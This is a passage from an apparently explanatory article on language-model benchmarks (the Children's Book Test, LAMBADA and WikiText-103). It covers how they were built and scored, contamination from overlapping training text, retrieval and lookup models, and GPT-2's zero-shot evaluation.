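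The test also differs from ordinary next-word prediction because the models are given the words after the gap. The LSTM puts each candidate into the sentence in turn and picks the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. This is fair because people see the whole sentence too. The Cropper question would make no sense without "had exaggerated matters a little". But the result can depend on words that have little to do with the choice. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differ only in a few decisive words. In a task about stereotypes, those words explained at most half of the difference in perplexity, and even the full stops contributed.

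*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) raises a different objection by pointing out that nobody had filtered the test's passages to keep only those where people need the wider context.

### Five test books

All 10,000 test questions come from five books, so the scores depend heavily on which five. The LSTM with context chose the correct name for 51.2 percent of the name questions in the validation books but only 41.8 percent in the test books. The self-supervised network dropped much less, from 70.4 to 66.6 percent, so its lead over the LSTM grew from 19 points on the validation books to 25 on the test books. Tuning on the validation books may explain part of the drop, but it can't explain why the score for always choosing the most frequent candidate, a rule with nothing to tune, rose from 29.9 to 33.5 percent.

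This makes it risky to compare a validation score with a test score. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues reported GPT-2's results on the validation books because one of the test books, *The Jungle Book*, was in GPT-2's training data. OpenAI later left the Children's Book Test out of GPT-3's results. The Cropper story is also free online, in Project Gutenberg's *Short Stories 1902 to 1903*.

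### Higher scores from more books

Scores rose quickly after 2015. In *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016) built a model that gives every word in the passage a weight for how well it fits the gap, then adds up the weights for all mentions of each candidate. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of many such models reached 71.0 percent on names. The right name was among its top two choices 86.9 percent of the time, so more than half of its mistakes were cases like Baxter and Cropper, where it ranked one wrong candidate above the right one. Adding up the weights favours frequent words, and accuracy fell when the answer was rarer in the passage than other candidates.

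Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, trained the same model on far more data. They made 14 million questions from thousands of other Project Gutenberg books, leaving out every edition of the validation and test books. Their ensemble reached 78.4 percent on names and 83.7 percent on common nouns, compared with a human score of 81.6 percent on common nouns. Changes to the model's design over the same period had added at most about two points.

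The kind of book still mattered. When the new training set was cut to the size of the old one, accuracy on the Children's Book Test dropped by around 10 percent, even though both sets had been made in nearly the same way. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test based on news articles, called the result impressive but questioned whether predicting the next part of a story is a good test of comprehension.

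Models that passed the human score of 81.6 percent still had room to improve. Bajgar and coauthors gave ten colleagues, none of them native English speakers, 100 validation questions that their ensemble had got wrong. With unlimited time, the colleagues correctly answered 66 percent of the questions about names and 82 percent of those about common nouns. From this the researchers estimated that people and the ensemble together could get more than 92 percent of the names and 96 percent of the nouns. The sample is small, but it suggests that careful readers can score well above 81.6 percent.

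## LAMBADA: guessing a last word that needs the whole passage

LAMBADA is a set of 10,022 short passages from novels, each with its last word missing. People could guess the word after reading the whole passage, but not from the last sentence alone. Paperno and colleagues built it because the Children's Book Test didn't guarantee this. LAMBADA also has no list of candidates, so a model has to choose the word from its entire vocabulary.

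### How a passage got in

The passages come from BookCorpus, a collection of free novels by little-known authors. Paperno and colleagues wanted obscure books because a model might have learned the plot of a famous one from other sources. After removing duplicates and potentially offensive material, they had 5,325 novels. They set aside 2,662 of these, with 203 million words, for training models and took the test passages from the rest, so the training novels include none of the books used for testing.

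Each passage consists of a final sentence and just enough complete sentences before it to make up at least 50 tokens. The average length, including the final sentence, is 75 tokens. A passage had to get through four filters:

1. Four simple language models each gave a probability to the missing word. If any of them gave it 0.00175 or more, about 1 in 570, the researchers discarded the passage.
2. One person read the whole passage and guessed the word. Between 84 and 86 percent of the remaining passages failed here.
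3. A second person did the same, which removed another 6 to 7 percent.
4. Up to ten other people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If anyone got the word, the passage was out. This removed 3 to 5 percent.

The researchers kept only about one in 25 of the passages that people read, and each passage kept cost $1.24. They used 4,869 for development and 5,153 for testing. Guesses had to match the original word exactly, because deciding which synonyms to accept for over 200,000 passages would have cost too much.

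In one of the surviving passages, a woman tells a man she had thought she was going to lose the baby. He says he was scared too. This surprises her, since the baby wasn't planned, and he replies:

"Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?"

By itself, the sentence could end with "drink", "dog" or "tattoo". The whole conversation makes clear that the man is denying he wanted the pregnancy to end. "Abortion" would fit the topic but not the article "a", so the answer is "miscarriage".

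This example is unusual because the answer doesn't appear earlier in the passage. More than 80 percent of LAMBADA's answers do, compared with less than 15 percent in a sample of the passages that people were given to judge. The filters favour repeated words because two people had to guess the novelist's exact word, and an earlier mention is a strong hint. It is practically the only possible hint for a character's name, and names make up 48 percent of the answers. Few answers are common verbs or adverbs, because people can often guess those from the last sentence alone.

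Some passages probably got into LAMBADA through lucky guesses. In another example, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery are discussing a craftsman. Flannery agrees that he was a great one, and the last sentence is "And Polish, to boot," said ___. The answer is Gabriel, but nothing clearly rules out Heather. If two readers each chose between those names at random, both would be right a quarter of the time.

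### Why the first models scored zero

Paperno and colleagues also made a control set of about 5,000 passages of the same size from the same test novels, but without any filtering. They tested each model on both sets. The perplexities in this table are for the missing word only:

| | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Control accuracy | Control perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random capitalized word from the passage | 7.3% | | 0% | |
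| N-gram model | 0.1% | 3,125 | 19.1% | 285 |
| N-gram model with cache | 0.1% | 768 | 19.1% | 270 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0% | 14,725 | 15.4% | 277 |
| LSTM | 0% | 5,357 | 21.9% | 149 |
| Memory network | 0% | 16,318 | 8.5% | 566 |

The LSTM got more than a fifth of the control words right, so being a poor language model in general doesn't explain its failure on LAMBADA. Picking a capitalized word at random was more accurate on LAMBADA than every model in the table.

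The first filter made these zeros likely. A model that gives the right word a probability below 1 in 570 will almost always rank some other word higher, so the four filtering models would have scored about zero on the remaining passages. The models in the table were different, but the filtering models included an n-gram model and recurrent networks, so the two groups probably had similar weaknesses. The LAMBADA paper acknowledges that standard language models were "bound to fail on it by design", but adds that people could still do the task, so a model that really understood language should manage it too.

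The perplexities are more informative. Adding a cache of words from the passage cut the n-gram model's perplexity by three quarters on LAMBADA but only 5 percent on the control set. Even so, the cached model almost never ranked the right word first.

### Picking the answer from the passage

The answer appears in 83 percent of the passages, so Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, made models choose only from words in the passage. This made the task far easier but ruled out a perfect score. Choosing the passage's most frequent word, ignoring very common ones such as "the", was right 11.7 percent of the time.

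Chu and colleagues then trained several reading-comprehension networks, including the Attention Sum Reader from work on the Children's Book Test, on 1.6 million BookCorpus passages whose last word also appeared earlier in the passage. The best network scored 49.0 percent on LAMBADA, and the right word was among its top two choices 65.4 percent of the time. On the control set it scored 9.3 percent, less than half the LSTM's score, because only 14.1 percent of the control answers appear in their passages. Chu and colleagues accepted that they had not solved language modelling in general.

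LAMBADA scores have been of two kinds ever since. *Universal Transformers* (2018) treats ordinary language modelling as the standard setup and reading comprehension, where the model picks a word from the passage, as a separate one. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019), which also limited its model to words in the passage, gives the previous records as 56.25 percent for a Universal Transformer and 63.24 percent for GPT-2. GPT-2 had to find the answer in its full vocabulary rather than in the passage, so the gap understates its advantage.

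The usual figure for human accuracy, 86 percent, also comes from Chu and colleagues and is one native English speaker's score on 100 development passages. The same person got 36 out of 100 on the control set. Because two people had already guessed each LAMBADA answer correctly, the 86 percent estimates how often a third person would agree with them. With only 100 passages, this person's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 92 percent, and other people may do better or worse, so a model that scores 88 percent hasn't clearly outperformed human readers.

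The researchers also labelled the 100 passages by what a reader needs to do. A passage can have more than one label:

| What the passage requires | Passages | Best network | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in the only name mentioned | 9 | 89% | 100% |
| Keeping track of who is speaking | 19 | 84% | 100% |
| Finding something mentioned earlier | 18 | 56% | 72% |
| Applying one rule about how stories or conversations work | 16 | 50% | 88% |
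| Using looser hints from events or dialogue | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Working out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to | 21 | 38% | 90% |
| Using outside knowledge | 24 | 21% | 88% |

So up to 28 of the passages needed little more than finding a name or following whose turn it was to speak. Although the passages came from obscure novels, some still required outside knowledge, often very basic, such as knowing that explosions make noise. The network scored 49 percent on average, but it was nearly perfect on the simplest passages and failed most of the harder ones.

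### One model, several scores

Current models predict tokens, so a tester has to decide what counts as getting a word right. Suppose a tokenizer splits "miscarriage" into "mis" and "carriage". If the test checks only the last token, the model is given "mis" and only has to predict "carriage". If it checks only the first, a model that would have completed the word as "misunderstanding" is marked correct.

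*Megatron-LM* (2019), which describes large models in the style of GPT-2, used a stricter rule. An answer counted as correct only if each piece of the word was the model's top choice, given the correct earlier pieces. The paper calls this equivalent to predicting the whole word, which is nearly true. The two can differ if, for example, the correct word is "Gabriel", a single token with a probability of 0.30, and "Heath" has 0.40 because it could begin either "Heather" or "Heathcliff", at 0.20 each. The rule then marks the model wrong even though "Gabriel" is the most probable name.

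The text also comes in two versions. The original release is in lower case, with spaces around punctuation and inside contractions, as in "i 've". OpenAI prepared another version that looks like ordinary prose. The difference matters for models trained on ordinary web pages and books. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model trained on many tasks written as instructions, and tested it on both versions. T0 scored 27.8 percent on the original text and 40.5 percent on OpenAI's.

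Both scores used a fill-in-the-blank prompt that OpenAI devised for GPT-3. In plain next-word prediction, the model has no indication that the next word must end the sentence, so it may predict a reasonable word that needs another after it. For GPT-2, OpenAI had instead filtered out very common words.

That filter probably explains a discrepancy reported in *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, a post by david5819 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The smallest GPT-2 scored 32.6 percent in a standard testing program that doesn't use the filter, but the model's official page gives 45.99 percent. The standard error was only 0.65 points, so random error can't account for the gap.

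The program was EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a free collection of tests that researchers often use to compare open models. Its *LAMBADA* page lists `lambada_openai`, which uses OpenAI's text, and `lambada_standard`, which uses the original. The harness also has fill-in-the-blank versions of both. EleutherAI's *lambada_openai* dataset includes machine translations into German, Spanish, French and Italian, but Paperno's readers had checked only the English. A German translation may well end in a different word, often a verb, which a reader could perhaps guess from the last sentence alone. DeepEval, another testing package, shows the model five worked examples by default in its *LAMBADA* test. A paper that reports only "LAMBADA accuracy" doesn't specify the text, format, language or number of worked examples.

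Many papers report perplexity on the missing word instead of accuracy, and this can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives the right word a probability of 0.9 in 80 passages out of 100 and 0.0001 in the other 20. Its accuracy is 80 percent and its perplexity is about 6.9. A second model gives the right word a probability of 0.3 every time and ranks it first in 60 passages. Its accuracy is worse, at 60 percent, but its perplexity is better, at about 3.3.

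### The novels as training data

Paperno and coauthors called LAMBADA's novels unpublished, but the novelists had put them on Smashwords, an e-book site. The novels came from BookCorpus. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found that its 11,038 books included only 7,185 different ones, with some occurring as many as five times. Unless the LAMBADA team removed duplicates before dividing up the novels, copies of the same book could have ended up in both the training and evaluation data.

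Sequels are harder to deal with because BookCorpus doesn't record which books belong to the same series. A small share of authors also wrote much of the text. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the top tenth of authors by word count had written 59 percent of the words. So the training novels may well include other stories about some of the characters in the test passages.

A bigger problem is that the division by novel protects the test only when researchers train on the supplied novels, which they now rarely do. OpenAI trained its early GPT models on BookCorpus, and Google used it for BERT. The Pile includes BookCorpus2, a newer collection of 17,868 books from the same site. Training on the Pile therefore probably exposes a model to some of the novels from which LAMBADA's passages come, including the missing words.

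*Megatron-LM* left BookCorpus out of its GPT-2-style training for this reason. It found that at most 1.4 percent of the test set's eight-word sequences appeared in the rest of the training data. Its models scored 45.2 percent with 355 million parameters, 61.7 percent with 2.5 billion and 66.5 percent with 8.3 billion.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* compared T0's 40.5 percent with 72.5 percent for a GPT-3 model of similar size, and suggested that GPT-3 led partly because it had trained on much of the test set. That may be true, but *Megatron-LM* reached 66.5 percent with a smaller model that was not trained on BookCorpus, so a model could get most of the way to GPT-3's score without that advantage. T0's low score must have had other causes as well.

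### Small models and new architectures

LAMBADA is no longer very difficult for large models, and even small ones now have the main skill it was meant to test. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models with only 410 million parameters could track people and things in a story as accurately as human readers. Earlier studies had found robust tracking only in much larger models trained heavily on computer code. The paper suggests this may be because those studies used more artificial tasks.

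Epoch AI, a research institute, still describes LAMBADA as a "widely used signal" of how well models use context. Much of that use comes from papers proposing new architectures, which often also report perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Many of these papers try to replace the Transformer's attention mechanism, which gives a model access to every earlier token but requires a lot of computation for long texts. Linear models instead compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size.

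LAMBADA and WikiText both clearly separate models of different sizes. In 64 training runs for Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that an ordinary Transformer's LAMBADA perplexity fell from 7.54 with 1.3 billion parameters to 5.47 with 3 billion and 4.60 with 8 billion. Its WikiText perplexity fell from 13.67 to 11.45 to 9.60. Architectures of the same size differed less. Across eight designs with 8 billion parameters, LAMBADA perplexity ranged from 4.20 to 4.63 and WikiText perplexity from 9.19 to 9.60.

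Small differences in accuracy are hard to trust at the scale of training most universities can afford. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data, moved accuracy by up to 4 points on LAMBADA and by 1 to 3 points on most other tests of the same kind. Most differences between architectures were too small to distinguish from this noise.

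This is a problem for papers that train each design once. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) compares models of about 500 million parameters, each trained with one seed, and LAMBADA is one of its seven zero-shot tests. Its attention model scored 25.3 percent on LAMBADA after training on 2 billion tokens. If another design had scored 27 percent, a reader couldn't tell whether the difference came from the design or the seed.

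Models with similar perplexities on WikiText-103 can also score differently on LAMBADA. *ParaTTT* (2026) presents models whose layers keep learning as they process text, by repeating an internal update. Two versions with 340 million parameters, trained with two and five repetitions, had best perplexities of 25.46 and 25.47 on WikiText-103. Their best LAMBADA scores were 26.93 and 28.44, where lower is better. The version with two repetitions may be better at using a story's context, but the gap could also be due to chance.

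*Flexformer* (2026) uses WikiText-103 in a more traditional way, training every model on the benchmark's own articles. At about 41 million parameters, both versions of its linear attention beat the other linear methods and nearly matched the ordinary Transformer. As with One Billion Word, training on the same text allows a fair comparison of methods, but the results are weaker evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

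Training for longer reduces the noise but doesn't make either test sensitive to every skill. These are some of Allen-Zhu's results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Canon layers, his own addition, mix information between neighbouring tokens:

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText perplexity | Answers from a given text | Facts among irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
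| Transformer | 4.60 | 9.60 | 64.7% | 51.3% |
| Transformer with Canon layers | 4.20 | 9.19 | 64.8% | 55.3% |
| Mamba2 (linear) | 4.30 | 9.36 | 61.4% | 39.2% |
| GDN2 (linear) | 4.23 | 9.38 | 61.3% | 42.7% |

Both linear models beat the plain Transformer on LAMBADA and WikiText but were worse at finding information in the text they were given. To isolate this weakness, Allen-Zhu put a few sentences giving people's birth years among 500 unrelated tokens and asked for one of the years. Every linear model did worse than Transformers of the same size.

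LAMBADA is unlikely to reveal this weakness. At 75 tokens, its passages are very short by current standards, though Epoch AI's page calls it a long-context benchmark. A fixed-size memory can easily hold the few names in such a passage. A story also offers several hints to the answer, unlike an arbitrary birth year, which appears once and can't be worked out from anything else.

Even the Transformers did poorly on questions that took two steps. A model might be given the facts that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, along with similar facts about two other pairs, and then have to give Bob's birth year without writing out any reasoning. Random guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers were right about 50 percent of the time when there was no other text, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when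 500 unrelated tokens surrounded the facts.

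## WikiText-103: predicting whole Wikipedia articles

WikiText-103 is a collection of about 28,600 Wikipedia articles, which models read from beginning to end. The score is perplexity per word on 60 test articles. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced the dataset, together with a model that can copy words from earlier in the text.

### Why whole articles

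The Penn Treebank was small, and the version most researchers used did not closely resemble real text. It was all in lower case, with no punctuation and with "N" in place of every number. An unknown-word symbol replaced every word outside the 10,000 most frequent. Merity and colleagues thought such a limited vocabulary unrealistic because many applications depend on predicting rare words, especially names. One Billion Word has a much larger vocabulary, but its sentences are in random order.

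WikiText-103 contains text from 23,805 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" and 4,790 rated "Featured". It leaves out sections that were mostly lists and puts a symbol in place of each formula, but keeps capital letters, punctuation and numbers. A number such as 8,600 counts as three tokens: 8, a comma and 600. The vocabulary contains every word that occurs at least three times, as in One Billion Word.

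| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training articles | | 600 | 28,475 |
| Training words | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Test words | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Share of unknown words | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

WikiText-2 is a smaller version with the same validation and test articles, but its perplexities aren't comparable with those on WikiText-103 because its vocabulary is smaller. Even in WikiText-103, the unknown-word symbol sometimes replaces a word needed to understand the text. For example, one sentence compares a mushroom with a related species whose name is missing. A "raw" release keeps every word. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) used the raw release to test models built on GPT-2 and still reported perplexity per word.

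The training articles average about 3,600 words, so a model can benefit from text much further back than in a 75-token LAMBADA passage. The articles are still short by current standards. Many fit entirely within the context window of the models in *Making the Most of your Model*, so those models can take in the whole article at once. Books in another collection, PG-19, average 69,000 words. The test set has only 60 articles, and OpenAI found in 2019 that one of them is also in the training set.

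### Copying from earlier in the article

Once an article has introduced someone called Rosenthal, a reader can often guess the name the next time "Mr." comes up. This is difficult for a recurrent network, which has to keep the name in its internal state while it processes the words in between. Merity and colleagues gave an LSTM a pointer, which can pick out any of the last 100 words and predict that it will occur again.

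At each step, the model compares its current state with its stored states at those 100 positions. It also makes a comparison with the sentinel, an extra vector that it learns in training and that stands for not copying. The comparisons produce 101 weights that add up to 1. The sentinel's weight, g, determines how much the model relies on the LSTM's ordinary prediction:

p(w) = g × p_vocab(w) + (1 − g) × p_ptr(w)

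Here p_vocab(w) is the probability the LSTM gives to the word w out of the whole vocabulary, and p_ptr(w) is the probability of w if the model copies. To get p_ptr(w), the model adds the weights of the positions where w occurs and divides the sum by 1 − g.

Suppose the LSTM gives "Rosenthal" a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a loss of 13.3 bits. The name occurs twice in the last 100 words, and the pointer gives those positions weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The sentinel gets 0.3, and other words share the remaining 0.1. The combined probability is 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.6, or just over 0.6, so the loss falls to 0.7 bits.

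In one Penn Treebank passage, the pointer found "rosenthal" 65 words back, although the name occurs only three times in the training text. In another, it went back 97 words and predicted "gen. douglas" where the text has "gen. noriega", a mistake the researchers thought a person would also make. The pointer helped most with the rarest words, but it also helped with some common ones, such as "billion" after an earlier amount in billions.

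The paper reports results only for the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Adding the pointer lowered test perplexity by 12 percent on the Penn Treebank, from 80.6 to 70.9, and by 20 percent on WikiText-2, from 100.9 to 80.8. The larger gain on WikiText-2 may be due to its larger vocabulary, which leaves more rare words to copy.

A cache serves much the same purpose as the pointer but needs no training. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) describes one that stores the network's recent states and the word that followed each, then raises the probability of words that followed states similar to the current one. On WikiText-2, a cache of 100 words did about as well as the pointer, and a cache of 2,000 words cut perplexity by 30 percent compared with the plain LSTM.

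Transformers gain much less from a cache, probably because their attention can already find earlier words. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) added a cache to Baevski and Auli's Transformer, and its perplexity on WikiText-103 fell only from 18.65 to 18.27.

### The penalty at the start of a block

Attention covers only the context window, so the tester has to split any article that doesn't fit. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token window. The simplest method is to score separate blocks of 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens. The model then has to predict the 2,049th token, the first in the second block, without seeing any of the preceding text.

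One WikiText-103 passage describes a rugby tour that Joseph Warbrick organised. Suppose his surname appears again later in the article, at the start of a block. A model that could see the earlier text might give the name a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Without that text, it might give the name a probability of 1 in 50,000, for a loss of 15.6 bits. In a block of 512 tokens, the extra 14.6 bits raise the average loss by 0.029 bits per token and the perplexity by 2 percent. The next few words are also harder to predict, because the model has so little text before them.

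A sliding window reduces the penalty. The tester moves the window forward a little at a time and scores only the new tokens at its end, which have plenty of text before them. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, trained Baevski and Auli's Transformer on blocks of different lengths. They then scored each version on the validation articles in both ways, moving the window one token at a time:

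| Tokens per block | Separate blocks | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 |
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

Each row shows two scores for the same model. Going from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens seems to lower perplexity by 0.46 with separate blocks, but by only 0.05 with a sliding window, so most of the apparent benefit came from having fewer block starts and very little from using more distant text. Even for the longest blocks, the sliding window lowers perplexity by 4 percent, twice the gap on the test set between Baevski and Auli's 18.65 and Transformer-XL's 18.3.

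Moving the window one token at a time cut the speed of the longest model from 14,700 tokens a second to 5. Moving it 512 tokens at a time, as Baevski and Auli did, gave the same perplexity at 2,500 tokens a second. *Megatron-LM* moved the window by 32 tokens. EleutherAI's evaluation harness uses separate blocks, which take little compute to score, and the penalty for using them shrinks as context windows grow. *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026) reports perplexity relative to a baseline model, which makes the choice of method less important.

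### Learning during the test

A tester can also let the model keep learning during the test, a method called dynamic evaluation. The model predicts a segment of the test text, the tester records the loss, and a training step updates the model before it reads the next segment. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) used this to help recurrent networks with patterns that repeat within a text. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, applied it to Transformer-XL and lowered its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.1 to 16.4.

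This is legitimate because the model makes every prediction before it receives the answer. Someone using the model to decompress the text could make the same adjustments after decoding each segment, so the saving in bits is real. Training on the whole test set before scoring the model would be cheating.

Comparing a model that learns during the test with one that doesn't is misleading. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) excluded results from models that do so from its comparison table. Its own model had a perplexity of 17.6, or 16.1 when it continued training through the test set.

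### Scores since 2016

These are some of the main results for models trained only on WikiText-103's own articles:

| Year | Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | LSTM | 48.7 |
| 2016 | LSTM with cache | 40.8 |
| 2017 | Gated convolutional network | 37.2 |
| 2018 | QRNN | 33.0 |
| 2018 | Baevski and Auli's Transformer | 18.65 |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL | 18.3 |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL with dynamic evaluation | 16.4 |
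| 2019 | Nearest-neighbour model with cache | 15.79 |

*An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) used a QRNN, a type of recurrent network, because an LSTM was three times slower. The largest drop in perplexity came with the switch to Transformers. Some later gains came from better training. Press and colleagues, for example, lowered the test perplexity of Baevski and Auli's design from 18.70 in their own run to 17.56 by training first on blocks of 128 tokens and then on blocks of 3,072.

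*Learning in the Recurrent State* (2024) reports a perplexity of 17.64 for a recurrent model with about 118 million parameters. If that figure is per word, the model beats Transformer-XL with fewer than half as many parameters.

*Megatron-LM* reached a perplexity of 10.81 in 2019, but it had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 170 gigabytes of other text. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* left this result out of its table as well, because it was unclear how much of the test set such a large collection contained.

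### Looking up the training text

The nearest-neighbour model at the bottom of the table is Baevski and Auli's Transformer with a lookup system added. After training, Khandelwal and colleagues ran the Transformer over its training set once more and stored an entry for each of the 103 million words. An entry consists of a vector representing the preceding text and the word that came next. During the test, the system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the one for the current text. It gives the words that followed them probabilities that depend on how close their vectors are, then mixes these with the Transformer's own prediction:

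p(w) = 0.25 × p_kNN(w) + 0.75 × p_LM(w)

Here p_kNN(w) is the probability of w from the lookup and p_LM(w) is the probability from the Transformer. Perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training or any new text. Adding a cache lowered it further to 15.79.

For example, one passage describes Anzac Day, when thousands of people in Australia, New Zealand and Turkey gather at memorials "to honour" the dead. The Transformer gives "honour" a probability of 0.025. The training set contains an almost identical passage, so the lookup gives the word a probability of 0.995. Mixing the two yields 0.27, which reduces the loss from 5.3 bits to 1.9.

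When the lookup misses the right word completely, the word keeps three quarters of its original probability, which raises its loss by only 0.4 bits. One success like "honour" therefore makes up for eight complete misses. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found this imbalance on WikiText-103, where lookup made predictions worse for 58 percent of tokens even though overall perplexity fell.

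To measure how much of the gain from lookup comes from near-copies, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, removed every stored passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the evaluation articles. Perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, eliminating about three quarters of the gain. This probably overstates the role of copying, because they also removed the text around each match. On PG-19's books, which repeat each other much less, most of the gain remained. Perplexity there was 50.95 without lookup, 43.93 with it and 44.97 after the same removal.

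Lookup also appears to do more than memorize. Khandelwal and colleagues trained another Transformer until it had memorized the training set, then mixed its predictions with the original model's. This lowered validation perplexity by only 0.1, while lookup lowered it by 1.9. Stored text seems to help only when the system can identify which passages are relevant.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, obtained about half of the gain without any stored text. They gave a Transformer a second output layer that used a different internal representation, and mixed the two layers' predictions. But they trained this layer on the same articles, including the near-copies, so it may have memorized some of them.

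Copying becomes a much bigger problem when a model can retrieve text from a larger collection. The RETRO model in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) had a perplexity of 18.97 on WikiText-103 when it retrieved passages from Wikipedia, compared with 22.96 for an ordinary Transformer. With a database of 1.8 trillion tokens, its perplexity was 3.92, which the paper attributes partly to overlapping text that its duplicate filter had missed.

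Retrieval still helped on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the database, and the RETRO paper concludes that leakage explains only a modest part of the model's gains. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues, 2023) instead attributes the gains largely to tokens shared between the database and the test text, and reports that even limited overlap could lower the loss considerably. Both could be right if matches shorter than eight tokens also help. Either way, the perplexity of 3.92 is probably due more to the many websites that copy Wikipedia than to RETRO's ability to model language.

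The perplexity of 15.79 is a more legitimate score, because the benchmark lets a model learn whatever it can from the training articles and the lookup system predicts each word before seeing it. The system needs far more storage, though, which perplexity doesn't measure. Xu and colleagues needed about 300 gigabytes to store the vectors for a model with only 268 million parameters. The lookup system is better at predicting Wikipedia, but that is weak evidence that it is better at anything else.

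Lookup doesn't seem to make the model write any better, for example. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, three professional editors and teachers each compared 45 pairs of passages, one written with lookup and one without. They preferred the passage written without lookup 51 percent of the time.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested lookup with larger models. They gave Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, access to a store that included WikiText-103's training articles. Its perplexity on the validation articles fell from 10.63 to 9.74. But its accuracy on school maths problems dropped from 14.8 to 12.1 percent, and it did slightly worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia that require combining facts from different places.

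They then made sure the retrieved words always included the right answer. For Llama 3, a newer model, perplexity on the HotpotQA answers fell from 158 to 8, but its score on the questions rose only from 25 to 50 percent.

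## GPT-2 in 2019: zero-shot scores and a check for copied text

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained on about 8 million web pages and announced in February 2019. Radford and colleagues tested it zero-shot on eight language modelling benchmarks, meaning they didn't train it on the benchmarks' own training sets or show it worked examples. It broke the records on seven of them. Because the web pages might include text from the benchmarks, the researchers also measured how much of the test text was already in the training data.

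### One model for every benchmark

Until then, researchers usually trained a separate model for each benchmark on the training text that came with it. The model with the best score on WikiText-103 was trained on Wikipedia articles, and the best on One Billion Word was trained on news sentences. Radford and colleagues called such systems "narrow experts". They suspected that training on one task and one kind of text was a major reason these systems did poorly on anything unfamiliar.

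Radford and colleagues instead trained one model on text that was as varied as possible. Web pages often contain a task together with its solution. On one page in the training data, someone called Burr says he hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. A model that gets better at predicting "parfum" here has learned a little translation, although nobody labelled the page as a translation exercise. In principle, a perfect predictor of all text would also be perfect at every task the text demonstrates. Radford and colleagues wanted to know how well a real model would do those tasks.

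Testing one model on every benchmark also required a tokenizer that could handle all of them. Older models had a fixed list of words, which differed from one benchmark to the next. GPT-2's tokenizer starts with the 256 possible byte values and merges frequent sequences into longer tokens, for a vocabulary of 50,257. It never merges letters with punctuation, which would fill the vocabulary with variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Any text can be written as bytes, so GPT-2 can assign a probability to any test set.

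### WebText and the missing Wikipedia

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, or points from other users' votes. OpenAI used karma as a simple sign that somebody had found the page interesting or funny. It had considered Common Crawl but found too much unintelligible text there. The Reddit posts contained 45 million links, none from after December 2017. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, OpenAI had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. That is about 7.7 billion words, 75 times as many as in WikiText-103.

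OpenAI also removed every Wikipedia page from GPT-2's training data, because many benchmarks use Wikipedia. This should have kept out WikiText-103's test articles, and it made the benchmark harder for GPT-2, which had to predict encyclopaedia articles without having trained on Wikipedia.

But other websites copy Wikipedia. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) describes a check by researchers with access to WebText, which OpenAI had not released. They picked 1,000 runs of 20 words at random from WikiText-103's training articles and found 12 of them, roughly 1 percent, in WebText. Text from the test articles may well have appeared in WebText at a similar rate.

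### Scores by model size

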